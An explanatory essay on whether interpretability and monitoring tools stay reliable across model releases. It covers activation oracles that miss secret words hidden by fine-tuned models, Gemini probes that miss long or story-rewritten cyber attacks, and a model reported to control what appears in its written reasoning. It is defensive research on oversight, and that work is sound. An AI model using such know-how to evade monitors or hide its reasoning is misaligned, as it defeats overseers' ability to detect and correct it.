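Refitting an SAE or a probe on the new model usually helps, but a July 2026 experiment found the opposite for activation oracles. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The five secret words were leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Some copies learned to give cooperative hints, and others learned to refuse any attempt to extract the word.

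The researchers then trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and one on activations from each fine-tuned copy, using the same questions and settings. They collected each copy's activations while it gave hints, refused, or talked about something else, and asked every oracle for the secret word. The table shows the results for cooperative copies fine-tuned only on the game.

| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
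|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained without any fine-tuned model was best at identifying the secret word. An oracle trained on the copy hiding "leaf" was especially poor at finding "leaf", though it could still find "moon". When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a copy to hide both words, the "leaf" oracle favoured "moon" and the "moon" oracle favoured "leaf". The weakness therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on the model it is applied to.

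The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on its activations could identify which of the five words was involved far better than chance. The probability the oracle gave to the right word recovered the most when the researchers removed its fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 only. The oracle had apparently learned not to pass the word on to its answer.

A likely reason is that every activation in the "leaf" oracle's training carried a trace of "leaf", while the questions and answers, which were the same ones used to train the other oracles, had nothing to do with the word. Ignoring the trace would then have removed a distraction without hurting the oracle's performance in training. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

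If it is right, an NLA could develop the same fault. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation of a model, for instance because a goal is always active. The reconstructor ends with a linear map that has an offset, so it can add c to every reconstruction regardless of the text. Mentioning c in the text would then not improve the reconstruction. The variance measure would not reveal the omission, since it compares each activation with the average, which already includes c. A goal that is active only sometimes would not be hidden, because the reconstructor would need information from the text to add the goal's vector only when it is present.

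The evidence for blind spots comes from one model of 8 billion parameters, five common words and a game. All the oracles found copies trained to refuse harder to read, and the differences between oracles were smaller on those copies. Bersia and Gaintseva also note that activations from a fine-tuned copy carry a recognisable signature of that copy, so a probe could be accurate without having found the word itself. Still, an auditor can check for blind spots with little extra work by keeping the oracle trained on the base model and using it alongside the newer one. Anything that only the base model's oracle reports is worth investigating.

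Other results suggest that these readers can work on a model they were not trained on. According to Bersia and Gaintseva, the 2025 work that introduced activation oracles showed that the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the input text did not contain it. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with an NLA found the cause more often than agents with other tools, and could find it even when the NLA had not been trained on the data behind the misalignment.

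### Production probes and longer inputs

Google DeepMind runs probes in its public Gemini products to detect attempts to get help with cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained the probes on 3,175 labelled prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer. Their main difficulty was a change in the inputs while the model stayed the same.

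Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about a million tokens, and collecting and loading activations for prompts of that length made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore trained on short prompts and tested on long ones, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The table gives error rates for some of the designs.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
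|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Best token per head, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Best window of 10 tokens (the chosen design) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose it scores each token of an attack 5 and every other token −1, and flags prompts that average above 0. A 900-token attack averages 5 on its own, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it raises the average only from −1 to −0.994. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens that it never saw in training, it spreads the weight across too many of them.

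Taking the highest-scoring token instead solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, about 59% of ordinary prompts with 900,000 tokens will trigger an alarm. The chosen design takes a weighted average over each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token counts for less. It did almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, and took only as much compute to train as a short-prompt probe.

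Every design missed many attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The chosen probe missed 42%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from their text, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues found that it works best to let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the rest, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. This also helps with portability, because the language model reads the prompt rather than the activations and keeps working unchanged when the developer replaces the monitored model.

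A small part of the training recipe depended on the probe's size. When the researchers tested their designs on Gemma-2 9B with a group of public classification datasets, a linear probe trained with the same settings as the larger probes had a median AUC of 0.81. Ordinary logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, reached about 0.95. The researchers attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for probes with 10 to 100 times as many weights. A poor result for a rebuilt probe may therefore come from the training procedure rather than the new model.

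Kramár and colleagues used only one Gemini model in their study of cyber attacks, so their results do not measure how well a probe fitted to that model would work on the next one. Their evidence on inputs is still relevant, because a new release often accepts longer prompts, more turns of conversation or new kinds of file. A probe could fail on these new inputs even if the model's activations on the old ones had not changed, and a test on the old inputs would not detect the failure.

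### The costs of a new release

Refitting a tool to a new model, checking it on cases where the answer is known, and searching for problems the old model did not have are separate tasks. The claim that assurance must start again with each model is truer of some of these tasks than of others. The resources needed for refitting vary enormously between tools.

| Tool | What refitting took |
|---|---|
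| Linear probe for harmful requests | 450 labelled prompts |
| Cyber-attack probe for Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,175 labelled prompts, and 100 training runs with different seeds |
| Activation oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model | About 18 hours on one high-end graphics processor |
| Crosscoder for two models of 8 billion parameters | About two days on one to three graphics processors |
| NLA | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model under study |
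| Gemma Scope, SAEs for Gemma 2 | About 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B |

Google DeepMind gave the last figure when it released Gemma Scope in 2024, and also reported storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. It trained a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. These collections require so many resources partly because they cover many layers, so that outside researchers can study whichever they like. Training one SAE at one layer, as Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, takes far fewer resources. Refitting a probe takes so little compute that there is little reason to avoid it, although the refitted probe still needs to be checked.

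Checking a detector usually takes more labelled data than fitting it. If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent examples, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a probe misses fewer than 1% of attacks therefore means testing it on at least 300 attacks and catching them all, and showing that it flags fewer than 0.1% of ordinary prompts means testing it on at least 3,000 of them without a false alarm. Real detectors make some mistakes, so they need more test examples than this. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts and tested on more than 50,000, although many of the test prompts were variations on the same attacks.

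For cyber attacks, a person can label a prompt once and reuse it for every future model. Hidden beliefs and goals are harder, because researchers have to build and verify new model organisms for each model. Bersia and Gaintseva had to fine-tune 20 copies of one model to study five secret words. An auditor running the same check on a frontier model with written refusals, long tasks and tools would need more copies, and each would cost much more.

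Searching has no natural end, because nobody can list in advance what a new model might have learned. NLAs and crosscoders make the search possible because they don't require a researcher to name the problem first. Reviewing the results takes the most human attention. Anthropic's investigator reduced its flagged transcripts to ten patterns that people could review, and sorting the candidates from the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen also required a language model.

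### Whether assurance has to start again

A developer can reasonably argue that interpretability work does not have to start over with each release, because most releases descend from an earlier model or use a similar recipe. Probes fitted on a base model lost at most about 0.01 of AUC on the eight successors that Tsatsos tested, and the oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B read its descendants better than oracles trained on those descendants did. Researchers can reuse labelled datasets such as FAR.AI's on any competent model. Comparing the new model with the old one narrows the search to what changed.

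Anthropic has also assessed whole releases by comparing them with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of an earlier, more capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, then argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning properties. This approach saves effort, and it is sensible if the earlier assessment was right.

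Less than six weeks later, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In its argument for Opus 5, Anthropic had compared it with a model whose rating now looked too confident. Such a comparison reveals only differences between models, so a fault they share can persist across releases until it is found another way.

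Small changes can add up over successive releases. In the earlier example of two clouds of activations 3 standard deviations apart, a turn of 17 degrees, the smallest that Tsatsos measured, lowers a probe's AUC from 0.983 to 0.979, a loss too small to notice on a test of a few hundred prompts. If each release turns the direction by 17 degrees, and each turn is unrelated to the ones before, the original probe's AUC falls to 0.955 after five releases and 0.81 after twenty. A developer who compared the probe's result only with its result on the previous release would see a small loss every time. Refitting the probe at each release, or always comparing with the first result, avoids this.

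Some failures happen in a single step and do not show up in averages. The light LoRA updates that Duan tested often lowered a probe's AUC by at least 0.05. The Gemini probe that averaged over tokens looked usable on short prompts but missed almost every long attack. Only a test on the updated model would have found the first failure, and only a test on long prompts would have found the second.

New capabilities can also make checks less reliable. Cooney and colleagues relied on written reasoning to confirm that their model organisms were lying. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If future models can keep a belief out of their reasoning, researchers will have fewer reliably labelled lies just when they most need lie detectors.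 Evaluation awareness similarly makes behavioural tests less reliable.

The evidence therefore suggests that a developer can reuse the method, the labelled prompts and often the old tool itself, but cannot assume that an error rate measured on the old model still holds. A new check is most needed after a fresh pretraining run, a new training method or a change in the inputs the product accepts. It is less needed after a light update to a model that has already passed, provided that the developer repeats at least a sample of the original tests.

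Developers can inexpensively test a tool that reads hidden information by fine-tuning a copy of the new model to conceal a fact, as Bersia and Gaintseva did with their secret words, and checking whether the tool finds it. Failure would show a fault in the tool, because the developer knows what is hidden. Success is weaker evidence that the tool works, since a word planted by a short fine-tuning run may be easier to read than a tendency that emerged over months of training.
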